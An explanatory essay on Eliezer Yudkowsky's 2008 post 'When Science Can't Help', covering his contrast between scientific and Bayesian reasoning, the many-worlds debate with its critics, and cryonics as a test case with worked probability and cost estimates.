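# "When Science Can't Help": Yudkowsky on questions that experiments cannot answer in time

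## What the essay argues and where it came from

*When Science Can't Help* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 15 May 2008. Yudkowsky argues that when no experiment can yet settle an important question, people have to judge it by probability and argument, because the experimental answer may come too late to use. His main example is cryonics, the practice of preserving legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope that future technology can revive them.

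Yudkowsky writes about human reasoning and artificial intelligence, and he helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main authors of the blog Overcoming Bias from its launch in November 2006. In 2008 he was posting almost daily. In March 2009 he founded the site LessWrong, with his old posts, now known as the Sequences, as its first content.

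Although the essay discusses cryonics and drug trials, it belongs to a series of posts on quantum mechanics that began on 9 April 2008. Yudkowsky's guide to the series, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, lists the posts on science and Bayesianism as digressions, but he had planned them. In *The Dilemma*, which he posted two days before the essay, he explains that he spent so long on physics partly to get one very clear example in which the rules of science and the rules of probability give different answers.

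### Science and Bayes

Yudkowsky uses "Science" with a capital S to mean an ideal, as distinct from what scientists do in practice. Under this ideal, a new theory has to make a new prediction, which is then tested, and the result alone decides between the theories, however elegant or well argued they are. He traces this strict rule to the founders of modern science. Learned people before them had long believed that they could work out the universe by thinking about it, and had got it badly wrong, so the founders resolved to trust nobody's reasoning, including their own.

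*Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, posted on 14 May, adds that the rule puts scientists' stubbornness to good use. Scientists who love their own theories can win only by running experiments that might disprove those theories, so a group of biased people ends up with fairly reliable knowledge. Yudkowsky compares this to the libertarian argument that markets get useful work out of selfish people without first reforming them.

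Bayesian reasoning starts elsewhere. A Bayesian holds beliefs as probabilities and changes them by Bayes's theorem as evidence comes in. To find the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence, take its probability beforehand, multiply by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divide by the probability of seeing the evidence at all. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

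P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, the post of 16 May, uses breast cancer screening as its worked example. Suppose that 1% of women who come for a routine mammogram have cancer, and that the test flags 80% of them and 10% of the women without cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the other 9,900, 990 test positive. So 80 of the 1,070 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.5%. Yudkowsky argues that 7.5% is the answer on those figures, and that nobody may round it down to "no" because the test isn't definite, or up to "yes" because pessimism seems wise.

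According to Yudkowsky, a scientist without a decisive experiment may believe almost anything that no experiment has ruled out, as long as the scientist moves to test it. A Bayesian does not have that freedom, in his view, because there is one right estimate before the experiment as well as after it, even if nobody can calculate it. Yudkowsky does not want to stop people from proposing strange hypotheses in public. A reader, Nick Tarleton, described the problem as "encouraging a private, epistemic standard as lax as the social one", and Yudkowsky added the remark to his post, saying that it made the point much better than he had.

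His main example of the clash is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) defines it as the view that many parallel worlds exist in the same space and time as ours. Critics dispute his conclusions about it, but the essay of 15 May does not depend on this example.

### The essay's examples

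The essay opens with an embarrassing theory that Yudkowsky held at eighteen. He thought consciousness came from closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that loop back into their own past, somewhere in quantum gravity. (He warns that this is nowhere near the whole story.) He had followed every rule he knew. The theory made a new prediction, that the tiny protein tubes in nerve cells called microtubules would turn out to support coherent quantum states, which a laboratory could look for. If he had spent ten years on the test and got a negative result, he would still have counted as a good scientist as long as he admitted it. An earlier post about the same theory, *My Wild and Reckless Youth*, gives the figure as thirty years.

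The earlier post also explains what could have warned him sooner. His theory made no "retrospective predictions": it accounted for the facts already known no better than "I don't know" did. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. When that ratio is 1, the odds don't change. A theory about time loops in the brain starts with long odds against it, and the evidence available at the time did not shorten them. He couldn't have known that the theory was false, but he could have known that it was a poor one to devote ten years to.

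Yudkowsky next answers a commenter, Gray Area, who had asked why he was concerned with untestable questions. He replies that people who follow the rules of Science hardly ever go wrong when they can run the test right away, so he has little to add about those cases. The questions he has in mind will one day have large, definite observable consequences, so they are not untestable in the usual sense. Nobody can easily test them now, but there is still a strong argument about them.

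Yudkowsky's first example is macroscopic superposition. A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states that we would ordinarily think exclude each other, and the question is whether a large object can be in one too. He says that finding out would take nanotechnological precision, very low temperatures and a clear stretch of interstellar space. He grants that none of this bears on the reader's life, but uses it to introduce a pattern: "Not everything with future consequences is cheap to test now."

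Evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by natural selection, is a more contentious example. Yudkowsky says its theories form a connected whole. Experimenters can readily test only some of them, but researchers need the others to derive the testable ones. When a prediction derived this way comes true, it also lends some support to those other theories, because if A makes B more probable, then observing B makes A more probable. Under Science, each untested theory taken alone would still be "not proven", and Yudkowsky wants a new verdict for such theories, something like "indirectly supported".

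The logic holds only if the untested part raised the probability of the prediction, a condition Yudkowsky doesn't spell out. A hypothesis that didn't make the prediction more likely gains no support when the prediction comes true. The essay has no worked example from evolutionary psychology in which a reader could check whether a hypothesis meets this condition.

Yudkowsky then spends most of the essay on cryonics. While discussing it, he asks why people so often hear "unproven" as "refuted", and first answers that they are sometimes right to, because it is suspicious if an experiment would be easy and nobody has done it. He adds that this is less suspicious than he used to think, because nobody seemed to be testing Seth Roberts's theory of appetite suppression, which had a good deal of anecdotal support. The mistake is to apply the same suspicion when the experiment would be hard. He guesses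 that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had met the same mistake when he told someone, "Your statements amount to saying that if AI is possible, it should be easy."

His other example is a drug trial of 1,000 people in which 56% of the control group recover, against 57% of those who took the drug. Yudkowsky calls this a finding that the drug "doesn't work well, if at all", though some people would call it "not proven" as well. The arithmetic supports his reading. If the two groups are the same size, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so the trial can't exclude a small benefit but makes a benefit of ten points or more very unlikely. "Not proven" is a bad label for this result because it also covers claims that nobody has been able to test at all, such as cryonics.

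The last paragraph is a joke in brackets. Yudkowsky writes that the result that disconfirms your theory is sometimes the extinction of your entire species: "You are now scientifically required to relinquish your theory." He congratulates the dead on recanting and invites them to try another hypothesis next time. He names no particular danger, but the stakes are higher than in the opening anecdote, where a young man risked losing ten years and other people could have learned from his mistake. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

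### The argument as premises

Yudkowsky never sets the argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Some questions have large future consequences but no affordable test now.
2. On some of these, a decision falls due before the test.
3. Declining to decide is itself a decision.
4. Argument can move the probabilities meanwhile.
5. So one should act on the best estimate available.

He states the first outright in the answer to Gray Area. He leaves the second, the deadline, to the examples, and not all of them have one. Nobody has to decide about superposed objects by a certain date, and a psychologist can hold a hypothesis at 60% for an entire career. Only the cryonics and extinct species examples have a deadline. The deadline matters a lot because without one, it is often sensible to keep the estimate open and wait for the experiment.

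Yudkowsky leaves the third premise implicit. He comes closest to stating it when he describes people waiting for the verdict of Science while their family and friends die.

As for the fourth, the essay assumes that strong arguments exist and tells readers to "think rationally", but gives little evidence that they can. Yudkowsky defended the assumption five days later in *Faster Than Science*. He points out that somebody has to choose which hypotheses to test, and that a blind choice among very many possibilities would never land on the right one. He imagines all the equations that 32 bits can specify, about four billion. If they start out equally likely, raising one to a probability of 10% takes nearly 29 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Raising it from 10% to 90% takes a little over six more. Most of the narrowing down therefore happens before the deciding experiment, and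 scientists who guess right must somehow have done it.

That seems correct, and it shows that evidence short of a decisive test can bring people much closer to the right answer. It is weaker support for trusting any particular person's argument on a question with no foreseeable test, since the scientists in the example eventually got their experiment and those who had guessed wrong found out. Yudkowsky acknowledges the difficulty in *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, where he warns that in this kind of reasoning "a single error in a hundred steps can carry you anywhere". If each of a hundred steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole chain is sound only about 37% of the time.

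The essay describes its conclusion as "a calculated bet you could only make rationally", and "bet" is the right word. Acting on the best estimate means weighing costs and benefits along with probabilities, rather than acting as if the likeliest hypothesis were true. Someone might think revival improbable and still find cryonics worth the money, while someone else might think it fairly likely and not care to pay. The essay has very little on costs or benefits beyond its figure of 150,000 deaths a day.

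Where there is definite experimental evidence, Yudkowsky says to "go with it", though readers often take the essay for an attack on experiment. He also accepts science's verdict on cryonics, which is "not proven". He says that people who hear a rejection in that verdict have added a step that is not part of the rules of science. In this respect the essay is milder than its neighbours in the series. He had claimed that Science and Bayes give conflicting answers about many-worlds, but they needn't conflict about cryonics, since a claim can be both unproven and, say, 20% likely. He complains that "not proven" doesn't help somebody who has to choose now.

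### Later standing

In 2015 an edited selection of the Sequences came out as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. *Rationality reading group part T*, a 2016 guide to the book, lists the essay as number 246, in the part called "Science and Rationality". The guide's summary mentions the ten wasted years but not cryonics. The essay was not among the series' favourites. On Yudkowsky's 2017 online contents page for that part, also titled *Science and Rationality*, it has a reader score of 87, compared with 418 for "That Alien Message", a story about how much a fast enough mind could infer from very little data.

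LessWrong included the essay in its "Sequence Highlights", 50 essays meant as an eight-hour introduction to what the site calls its foundational texts. It is one of four under the heading "Science Isn't Enough". The site's blurb for *Science Isn't Enough* calls the scientific method "crude, inefficient, and inadequate" for keeping people out of doomed lines of research, which again reflects the essay's lesson about the eighteen-year-old rather than the one about the deadline. Akash, who posted notes on the Highlights in July 2022, does include cryonics, and correctly says that if nobody could have run the experiment, the lack of a result is no reason to change one's mind. But the same note ends by saying that "Science fails us" when today's technology can't test a prediction, which fits the essay's title better than it fits what Yudkowsky wrote about cryonics.

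## Does science have nothing to say before the experiment?

In *When Science Can't Help*, Yudkowsky asks how Science could show which theory is right before the test, and assumes that it can't. He also assumes that a careful person, reasoning alone, can sometimes tell. His argument depends on both claims, and critics have disputed each.

### Many-worlds as the proof

Yudkowsky offers the many-worlds interpretation as proof of the first claim. Physicists describe a quantum system by its wavefunction, which covers all the states that a measurement might reveal. Between measurements, the wavefunction changes smoothly, following the Schrödinger equation, and usually spreads over many states. Yet anyone who makes a measurement sees a single result. The standard explanation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg in Copenhagen in the 1920s, is that measurement makes the wavefunction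 collapse onto one of those states. A formula called the Born rule gives the probability of each state.

In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse. On his view the Schrödinger equation applies to the measuring device and the physicist as well, so after the measurement there is a version of the physicist for every possible result. The versions can't detect one another, because contact with the air, light and everything else around them destroys the interference between the branches (physicists call this decoherence). Each physicist sees one result, as with collapse, and no one can currently do an experiment that distinguishes the two accounts.

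In *The Dilemma* Yudkowsky says that many-worlds is simpler in a strict sense: if you wrote both hypotheses as computer programs, the many-worlds program would have fewer lines. Both programs would run the Schrödinger equation, but the collapse program would also need instructions for when to stop, pick one branch and delete the rest. The enormous number of worlds doesn't make the many-worlds program longer, because the worlds are only its output. Similarly, a program that prints every whole number is much shorter than one that prints a particular thousand random digits. Yudkowsky adds that collapse would be a faster-than-light, loosely specified process unlike anything else in physics.

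Solomonoff induction formalizes this idea by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit in the program that describes it. If collapse took ten more bits than many-worlds, it would start at odds of about 1,000 to 1 against. Since both predict the same results, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and no experiment would change those odds.

Yudkowsky says that a physicist who rejects many-worlds is still obeying the rules of Science, because the theory makes no new prediction and nobody can see the other worlds. Under those rules, elegance alone is not enough to replace a successful theory. Otherwise, people could add angels to their theories because they found angels elegant. He accepts that the rule has this purpose but thinks it gives the wrong answer in this case.

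The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, found no sustained argument in the three posts he read, which did not include the essay of 15 May, so he built one on Yudkowsky's behalf. He took Yudkowsky to think that the order in which theories arrive matters, that simplicity and beauty favour many-worlds, and that Bayes's theorem supports the same conclusion. In this argument, most scientists go against Bayesianism by insisting on choosing between theories by evidence, and they ought to change their ways.

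Pigliucci grants that the order in which hypotheses arrive may matter for a while, but not in the long run. He doubts that anyone can show many-worlds to be simpler, and says that doing so wouldn't settle the matter, since the simpler or more beautiful hypothesis has often been wrong. He also suspects that Bayes's theorem can't decide the question "precisely because the data doesn't help to move the priors".

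Pigliucci is right that the data can't change the priors, but Yudkowsky is arguing about what the priors should be to begin with. A reader called ianpollock replied under Pigliucci's post that anyone can invent five alternatives to a scientific theory that make all the same predictions, but probability theory doesn't treat them as equals, because some are more complex than others. Pigliucci's remark about the historical record is a better objection. If simplicity has often misled physicists, they should give it less weight, though the simplicity they judged by eye may not have been the kind a programmer could count.

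Other readers denied that this is a quarrel with science. One of them, tonyf, said that scientists have always used simplicity as well as data, since otherwise they would have to prefer whichever theory someone proposed first, which would be "just crazy". Another gave an example in which one person says that humans evolved from apes and that God then gave them souls nobody can examine, and a second person later says that they simply evolved. Scientists can accept the second account without waiting for an experiment to separate the two. If scientists already use simplicity in this way, the dispute over many-worlds is a technical one about which theory is simpler, and tonyf wasn't sure of the answer. He had not yet seen a clear derivation of the Born rule from the rest of the theory. If many-worlds needs an extra postulate to get the rule, that postulate adds to the length of the program.

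The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism* (2012), concedes more than Pigliucci does. Supporters of many-worlds often compare doubters to people who refused to believe that the earth goes round the sun. Aaronson agrees that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics, if the theory holds for the whole universe and nothing new turns up, but he calls the inference "brittle". It is hard to imagine a discovery that would put the earth back at the centre of the solar system, whereas physicists know roughly what would rule out the other worlds: a process, perhaps connected with gravity, that collapses large superpositions. He describes a proposed experiment to look for interference between two very slightly different states of a gravitational field. If the interference didn't appear, that result would rule out the parallel worlds.

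He also rejects the charge that believing in only one world is parochial. Anyone can imagine flying above the solar system and seeing that the earth is one planet among several, but it isn't clear that anybody could look at the many worlds from outside.

Aaronson had bet $100,000 that the laws of physics allow large quantum computers. He would give odds of about 50/50 that quantum mechanics holds all the way up to everyday objects. No experiment has settled that question and he reaches his odds by argument, so he is not following the rule that Yudkowsky ascribes to Science. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much the argument can establish. A theory with a real, detectable collapse would probably need a longer program too, but physicists have several times found something new when they explored a new scale, and anyone who penalises a theory for its length has to weigh that record against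 the penalty.

### How scientists screen hypotheses

Readers with research training objected that the essay misdescribes how scientists treat a bad idea. One commenter, who had spent a few years in graduate school, described learning to write grant applications. An application begins with the known facts of the field, and in a good one the hypothesis looks obvious by the time it appears. Ideally the reviewer, a senior person in the field, has already thought of it. Falsifiability is a separate question that comes up later. The commenter wrote that nobody would have funded ten years' work on the theory Yudkowsky held at eighteen, and that funders would be following the ideals of science in judging it testable but stupid.

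Another commenter, who works on consciousness, listed the questions that such a theory would face at a funding body or a conference. Is it consistent with existing theories, and if not, does it solve any of their problems? What is the mechanism, and can you show us the equations? What would you produce with three years of funding? The commenter cited a survey as proof that researchers can rank theories that nobody has yet falsified.

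In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) report how promising 166 consciousness researchers found ten theories, rated on a five-point scale. The researchers had attended their association's annual conference in 2018 or 2019. Quantum theories had the lowest average rating, with 14.3% of the researchers calling them promising and 53.9% calling them unpromising. Almost as few, 14.4%, called the microconsciousness theory promising, but far more of its ratings were neutral. Predictive processing, a family of theories about how the brain predicts its sensory input, was the most popular, with 61.3% calling it promising.

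The theory from Yudkowsky's youth was a quantum theory of consciousness, so the survey is directly relevant to his example, though it can't show what researchers would have told him twenty years earlier. A second commenter pointed out that 46% of the answers were neutral or favourable. The first commenter replied that "neutral" probably meant people had never found the theories worth studying. Both may be right, since the questionnaire didn't define "promising". A researcher might call a theory unpromising because it looks false or because it is hard to do anything with.

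Researchers have also examined quantum theories. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (2021), a review of 68 articles on 29 theories, lists them among the three kinds with the most articles. In a more recent review, *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026), Ma and Wang assess such theories without a decisive test. They ask whether the proposed quantum processes are feasible in warm, wet brain tissue, whether those processes would explain experience if they did occur, and whether an experiment could tell the quantum explanations apart from ordinary ones. Only the last question is about testing. They say many of the theories just attach words like "entanglement" to experience without committing to a mechanism.

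So the premise is false as a description of what scientists do. Yudkowsky could answer that he was describing an ideal. Peter Turney, a reader with a doctorate in the philosophy of science, addressed that answer in a comment under *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (2008), a later post in the series. He said that the "Science" in these posts is essentially Karl Popper's. Popper held that scientists can't prove a theory but can show it to be false, and later philosophers have criticised and revised his account at length. One difficulty is that the observation meant to refute a theory is itself a small theory, which could also be wrong.

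The commenter with the grant applications nevertheless conceded that the objection didn't seem to undermine the series, because the series is about what science does with rational ideas that can't be tested, and the objection was about stupid ideas that can be. Rejecting bad hypotheses doesn't tell anyone how likely a good one is, or what to do about it in the meantime.

Screening can also be too strict. Another reader of the series said that scientists learn what counts as a legitimate question mostly by example, as apprentices in a narrow subfield, and that the skill doesn't carry over well to other subfields. They learn to stay close to known mechanisms and to hypotheses that sound like earlier successes. This reader thought this training rightly leads scientists to exclude Roger Penrose's quantum theory of the mind and detailed predictions about 2050, but also leads them to exclude simple,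 useful hypotheses, such as that most possible AIs would destroy the world if built. Expert judgment before the test is therefore most useful on questions close to what a field has already done, and many of the questions Yudkowsky cares about are far from that.

### Trusting one's own reasoning

When scientists judge theories before testing them, they usually do it in groups, and on subjects where experiments have corrected their earlier judgments. Yudkowsky asks individuals to do this with less help. He knows this is risky, because he wrote in his post of 14 May that the scientific method assumes people are "too stupid and self-deceiving" to use probability theory directly, and he doesn't think teaching them more of it would solve that problem.

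Yudkowsky's example in *The Dilemma* is Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved that Bayesians with the same priors cannot agree to disagree. Aumann is also an Orthodox Jew who helped with a project to test the Torah for hidden prophecies and concluded that it had failed to confirm them. Yudkowsky asks whether you would want Aumann to believe that he could forget about experiments once he had the right theory of induction. He adds that most scientists "will not rise to the level of Robert Aumann".

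Some people may be able to judge ideas without waiting for an experiment. Yudkowsky suggested in *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* that people who have lost trust in the sanity of those around them seem able to judge strange ideas on their merits. Robin Hanson replied in the comments that the experience produces a "high variance response", in which some people become more rational and others "fall even deeper into delusion". He wrote that both the most rational and the most irrational people have usually been through it.

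If Hanson is right, people who stop trusting the experts learn very little about their own judgment from their distrust, because cranks are about as likely to lose that trust as unusually clear thinkers are. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky offered data, but most people who have met a few cranks will find Hanson's reply plausible.

Even friends of the project have doubts about how well Yudkowsky himself carries it out. Scott Alexander defended him against the charge of being anti-science in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), but said he finds Yudkowsky overconfident "a lot of the time". A member who left the site was harsher, arguing in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that the Sequences teach people to prefer thought experiments to real ones, and that this inevitably leads to errors.

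Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had helped to found, extends the problem to philosophy in *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn’t*. Philosophers rarely get decisive evidence, so they have to rely on their own reasoning, and he thinks the results are poor. In the largest survey of philosophers at the time, 25% favoured an ethics of duties, 24% an ethics of consequences and 18% an ethics of virtues. He argues in Bayesian terms that when each piece of evidence is weak, the answer depends more on having good priors and updating them accurately, which people are bad at.

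He also looked at scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People with graduate training in philosophy averaged 1.32 out of 3. A crowd waiting for fireworks by the Charles River averaged 1.53, students at MIT 2.18, and people at a LessWrong meetup 2.69. The people at the meetup may well have seen the puzzles before, and three puzzles with known answers don't measure how well anyone judges a question whose answer nobody knows.

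Under the same post, a reader objected that distrust isn't the only reason for doing experiments. Even a perfect Bayesian, the reader wrote, couldn't find out what causes what just by applying Bayes's theorem repeatedly. If A affects B and B affects C, the frequencies an observer records may fit equally well with the reverse, in which C affects B and B affects A. Someone who changes A and watches C can tell the difference. Another commenter answered that a randomised experiment is a special case of Bayesian reasoning about causes. That may be so, but the reasoner still has to do the experiment.

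The philosophers Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly complain more generally that a Bayesian posterior doesn't show how hard a question is or whether your method will reach the truth efficiently. Two people who start from different priors can both follow Bayes's theorem perfectly and still disagree widely for as long as the decisive evidence is missing.

### Allowing for a bad argument

People who have to rely on an argument can at least include the chance that it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to do this. They were writing about risks such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the earth, where a scientific report gives a tiny probability of disaster. The report, they point out, can only give the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Write X for the event and A for "the argument is sound":

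P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

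One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals give, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also argue that a sound argument needs an adequate background theory, an adequate model built from it, and correct calculations. If each part has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has only about a 51% chance of being sound.

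The same formula works for an argument that something is probably true. Suppose an argument gives a conclusion a probability of 95%, you think there is an even chance that the argument is sound, and you would put the conclusion at 10% if it weren't:

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.525

With these illustrative numbers, the answer is 52.5%, far below 95%. The paper says that the correction matters little for moderate probabilities and lowers very high ones, but its authors have in mind arguments that are almost certainly sound. Here the correction is large because the argument has an even chance of failing. Aaronson's view of many-worlds is similar: he finds the argument good if quantum mechanics holds at every scale, and gives about even odds that it does.

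The hardest number to choose is the 10%. A bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false, so this figure should be roughly the probability you would have given the conclusion if you had never heard the argument. If it were 40%, the answer would rise to 67.5%, and if it were 1%, the answer would fall to 48%. The 50% chance that the argument is sound is also a personal judgment, and an argument for that judgment could also be flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, but say that even crude estimates are enough to change how we see some risks.

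A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If it also has an even chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 25%. If one sound argument is enough to justify an estimate of 95%, adding the second raises the overall estimate from 52.5% to about 74%. The second argument adds much less if it rests on the same assumptions as the first, because the two then tend to fail together.

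## Cryonics as the test case

Robert Ettinger made the case for cryonics in a 1964 book. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, he thought future surgeons could probably repair the damage from freezing, using machines that might work on a single brain for decades or centuries. In 1967 a Californian society preserved the first person, psychology professor James Bedford. Providers now try to avoid ice altogether through vitrification. They replace much of the water in the tissue with antifreeze-like chemicals, so that the tissue hardens into a glass when they cool it, and store it in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C.

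Cryonicists claim that a person can still be saved as long as the brain structures that hold memories and personality are intact enough for some future technology to read or repair. They don't claim that anyone can revive preserved patients today. They call the point after which a person can no longer be saved "information-theoretic death". It can come well after a doctor has declared the person dead, and the preservation has to happen in between.

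Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who has argued for cryonics for decades, describes the clinical trial it would need. Researchers would preserve some subjects, wait a hundred years, and see whether the doctors of 2125 could revive them. Anyone dying now has to choose before the results come in, and Merkle phrases that choice as "Would I rather be in the control group, or the experimental group?"

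### What the lack of a revival shows

In *When Science Can't Help*, Yudkowsky answers people who reject cryonics as unproven by arguing that missing evidence counts against a claim only to the degree that you would have expected to see it if the claim were true. He contrasts cryonics with snake oil sold as a cure for cancer. If the snake oil worked, somebody would have run a controlled study by now, or doctors would at least be reporting amazing recoveries.

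The rule follows from Bayes's theorem, and some made-up numbers show how much it matters. Suppose you give the snake oil a 20% chance of working before you look for reports. If it works, there is a 5% chance that you will find none. If it doesn't, there is a 98% chance. You look, and find nothing:

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 0.013

The probability falls from 20% to about 1.3%. Suppose cryonics also starts at 20%. Nobody has revived a cryonics patient, but nobody would expect to with present technology, even if revival will one day be possible. If the chance of seeing no revival by now is 99.9% when cryonics works and 100% when it doesn't, the probability falls only to 19.98%. Yudkowsky compares this to gaps in the fossil record, which are weak evidence against evolution because so few animals fossilise.

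This answers one bad objection, but it gives no reason for the 20%. Someone who started at 0.1% would also stay at 0.1%. Yudkowsky says he won't go into the arguments for cryonics "at the moment", and offers only the thought that whatever preserves the pattern of your synapses preserves as much of you as a night's sleep does. Even if that's right, it is a claim about what a person is, and doesn't establish whether cryonics preserves that pattern.

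The rule also works against some of cryonics' supporters. Merkle emphasizes the "striking lack of evidence" that revival is impossible, but that lack is only weak evidence that revival is possible. Even if current methods destroy the information, we might well have no proof of it yet, because very few people are studying the question and nobody knows exactly which structures they would need to find missing.

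### From a probability to a bet

Merkle sets out the choice in a table:

| | Revival succeeds | Revival fails |
|---|---|---|
| You signed up | You are alive again | You stay dead, and the insurance money is gone |
| You didn't | You stay dead | You stay dead |

The insurance is there because customers often pay through a life insurance policy. Only one of the four boxes has a survivor in it, which makes signing up look like an easy decision, but Merkle adds that you still have to put a value on the outcomes and estimate the chance of success. If p is the probability of a successful revival, V its value to you and C the cost, signing up is worthwhile when:

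p × V > C

In March 2009, Robin Hanson estimated on Overcoming Bias what cryonics would be worth to someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that. If they discount future years at 2%, counting from the moment of revival, a very long life is worth $100,000 / 0.02, or $5 million. Hanson halved this because they might only half identify with the person who wakes up. A 5% chance of the remaining $2.5 million is worth $125,000, which he said was about the highest price for cryonics at the time.

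The result depends heavily on choices unrelated to biology. For instance, Hanson doesn't discount the wait before revival. Discounting a hundred-year wait at the same 2% would cut the $125,000 to about $17,000. The price also matters. Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit provider, charges $45,000 to preserve a brain with chemical fixatives, and at that price Hanson's customer would break even at a probability of 1.8%.

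Hanson estimated p by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps that would all have to succeed. The spreadsheet *Cryonics Probabilties* lists the steps and collects several people's estimates. Hanson gave 80% to each of nine steps, including that civilisation survives and that the patient stays frozen throughout, and 50% to the remaining step, that brain science produces working models of the relevant cells. The product is 6.7%, or about 1 in 15.

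He returned to the question in *Cryonics Chances* (2024) with eight steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

| Step | Hanson's estimate |
|---|---|
| You die in a way that allows prompt preservation | 90% |
| The organisation turns up and does it competently | 90% |
| Preservation saves enough information | 50% |
| A sufficiently advanced civilisation arises | 80% |
| It chooses to revive you | 90% |
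| Your organisation and its successors keep you until then | 15% |
| Your new life is decent | 95% |
| You care about that future person now | 95% |

These multiply to about 4%, close to the total from 2009, but Hanson had changed his mind about what was likely to go wrong. He had once given the patient an 80% chance of staying frozen, and now he thought the organisation would probably fail. It's hard to put much trust in a total that barely moves while one of its parts falls from 80% to 15%.

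In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle warns that people multiply the probabilities of steps as though they were independent when they aren't. If your cryonics organisation has survived, then so has civilisation, so discounting fully for both risks makes the answer too low. Jeff Kaufman, whose long list of possible failures is in the same spreadsheet, deals with this in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* by making each guess on the assumption that everything before it has gone well, as Hanson does. This makes the multiplication valid, but people may not be able to make such guesses consistently. When Hanson polled his followers on each of his eight steps and on the overall chance, the product of their answers for the steps was about 60 times smaller than their direct estimate.

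Other totals in the spreadsheet run from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 2,500. Merkle's figure of 85% or more is much higher because he assumes a good preservation, no collapse of civilisation, and the arrival of the molecular technology needed for repair. Most of the doubt in the other estimates is about these assumptions.

LessWrong's reader surveys give some evidence on whether people separate how likely they think cryonics is to work from whether they sign up. Gwern, in *LessWrong and cryonics*, discusses a pattern that appeared in the 2012 and 2013 surveys. In 2013, newcomers gave the average cryonics patient a 21% chance of being revived, and none of them had signed up. Experienced members put the chance at 15%, but 13% of them had signed up. Scott Alexander, who ran the surveys as Yvain, suggested that experienced members had become more willing to take a bet that would probably fail but was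 worth the price.

That explanation relies on group averages, which can hide differences between individuals. Another member, Mitchell Porter, found that experienced members who had signed up gave an average estimate of 26%, against 12% for those who hadn't. Gwern pooled 3,920 responses from five surveys and found a correlation of 0.27 between a person's estimate and how far they had moved towards signing up. The correlation between signing up and karma, the site's measure of standing, was only 0.06. Time on LessWrong may still have made some people better at deciding which gambles to take, or the site may have attracted committed cryonicists in its early years.

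### The ambulance and the hospital

Some people say, "Call me when cryonicists actually revive someone." Yudkowsky answers with Mike Li's analogy that this is like refusing to get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital. A customer quoted in CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, called cryonics an "ambulance to the future", though he also called the opportunity "remote and probably speculative".

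Li is right that a patient who waits to see whether the ride succeeds can't take it. But people get into ambulances because they know there is a hospital to go to, and because ambulances have already carried millions of patients there. A cryonics patient depends on a hospital that nobody has built and on a series of caretakers, most of whom aren't born yet. Cryonics could still be worth trying if the alternative is certain death and the price is reasonable, but the analogy doesn't help us estimate whether the chance of success is 20% or one in a million.

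Some people doubt that a future civilisation would want to revive them. Respondents to Hanson's poll gave a median chance of about 81% that a civilisation able to revive them would choose not to. Hanson thinks this is quite wrong and puts it at 10%. Revival might eventually cost so little that a few friends or a small charitable fund could pay for it. This is a better argument for expecting revival than the one in a note on the spreadsheet, where somebody argues that everyone would be desperate to bring back George Washington if his body had lasted until now. That may be true of Washington, but it is less obvious for one of thousands of cryonics customers.

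Opportunity cost is a more serious objection. One of Hanson's commenters argued that cryonics would be a poor use of money even if it were certain to work, because spending on global health or on reducing the risk of human extinction would buy more years of life per dollar. On this view, C in the formula should be the value of the best alternative use of the money. This seems right for anyone choosing between cryonics and a donation. The objection is weaker for someone who would otherwise buy a nicer car, and most people don't hold their own medical treatment to that standard.

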